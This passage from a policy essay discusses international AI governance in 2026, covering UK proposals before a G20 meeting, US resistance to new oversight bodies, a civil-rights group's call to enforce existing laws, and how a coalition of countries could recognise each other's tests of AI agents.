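The UK promised details of the new standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact's first aim, that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, is close to what the ITU plans to study for agents. But all three proposals are mainly about advanced models and their developers, and none sets out how to check that a procurement company obeys a buyer's stop order.

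The US is the largest obstacle. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported that the US would press other G20 members not to set up new oversight bodies. President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The same article puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's.

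Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world treaty would take years while companies carry on. He would rather the EU and the US enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison or fines in the billions. His argument is persuasive for an attack on a real company, which is already illegal. But enforcing existing laws is less helpful to a supplier that wants to know whether a foreign agent has passed a decent test, because none of those laws makes the laboratories' results comparable.

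*King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) describes UK talk of a regulatory "coalition of the willing". Such a group could do a good deal without the US or China. If its members recognised one another's tests and required one before an agent could handle payments or public services, American and Chinese vendors would have to pass a test to sell such agents in any member country, and one pass would be valid in all of them. The members would need enough customers between them to make the test worth taking, and enough skilled evaluators to run it. The UK has offered to share its AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries, which would help them evaluate agents.
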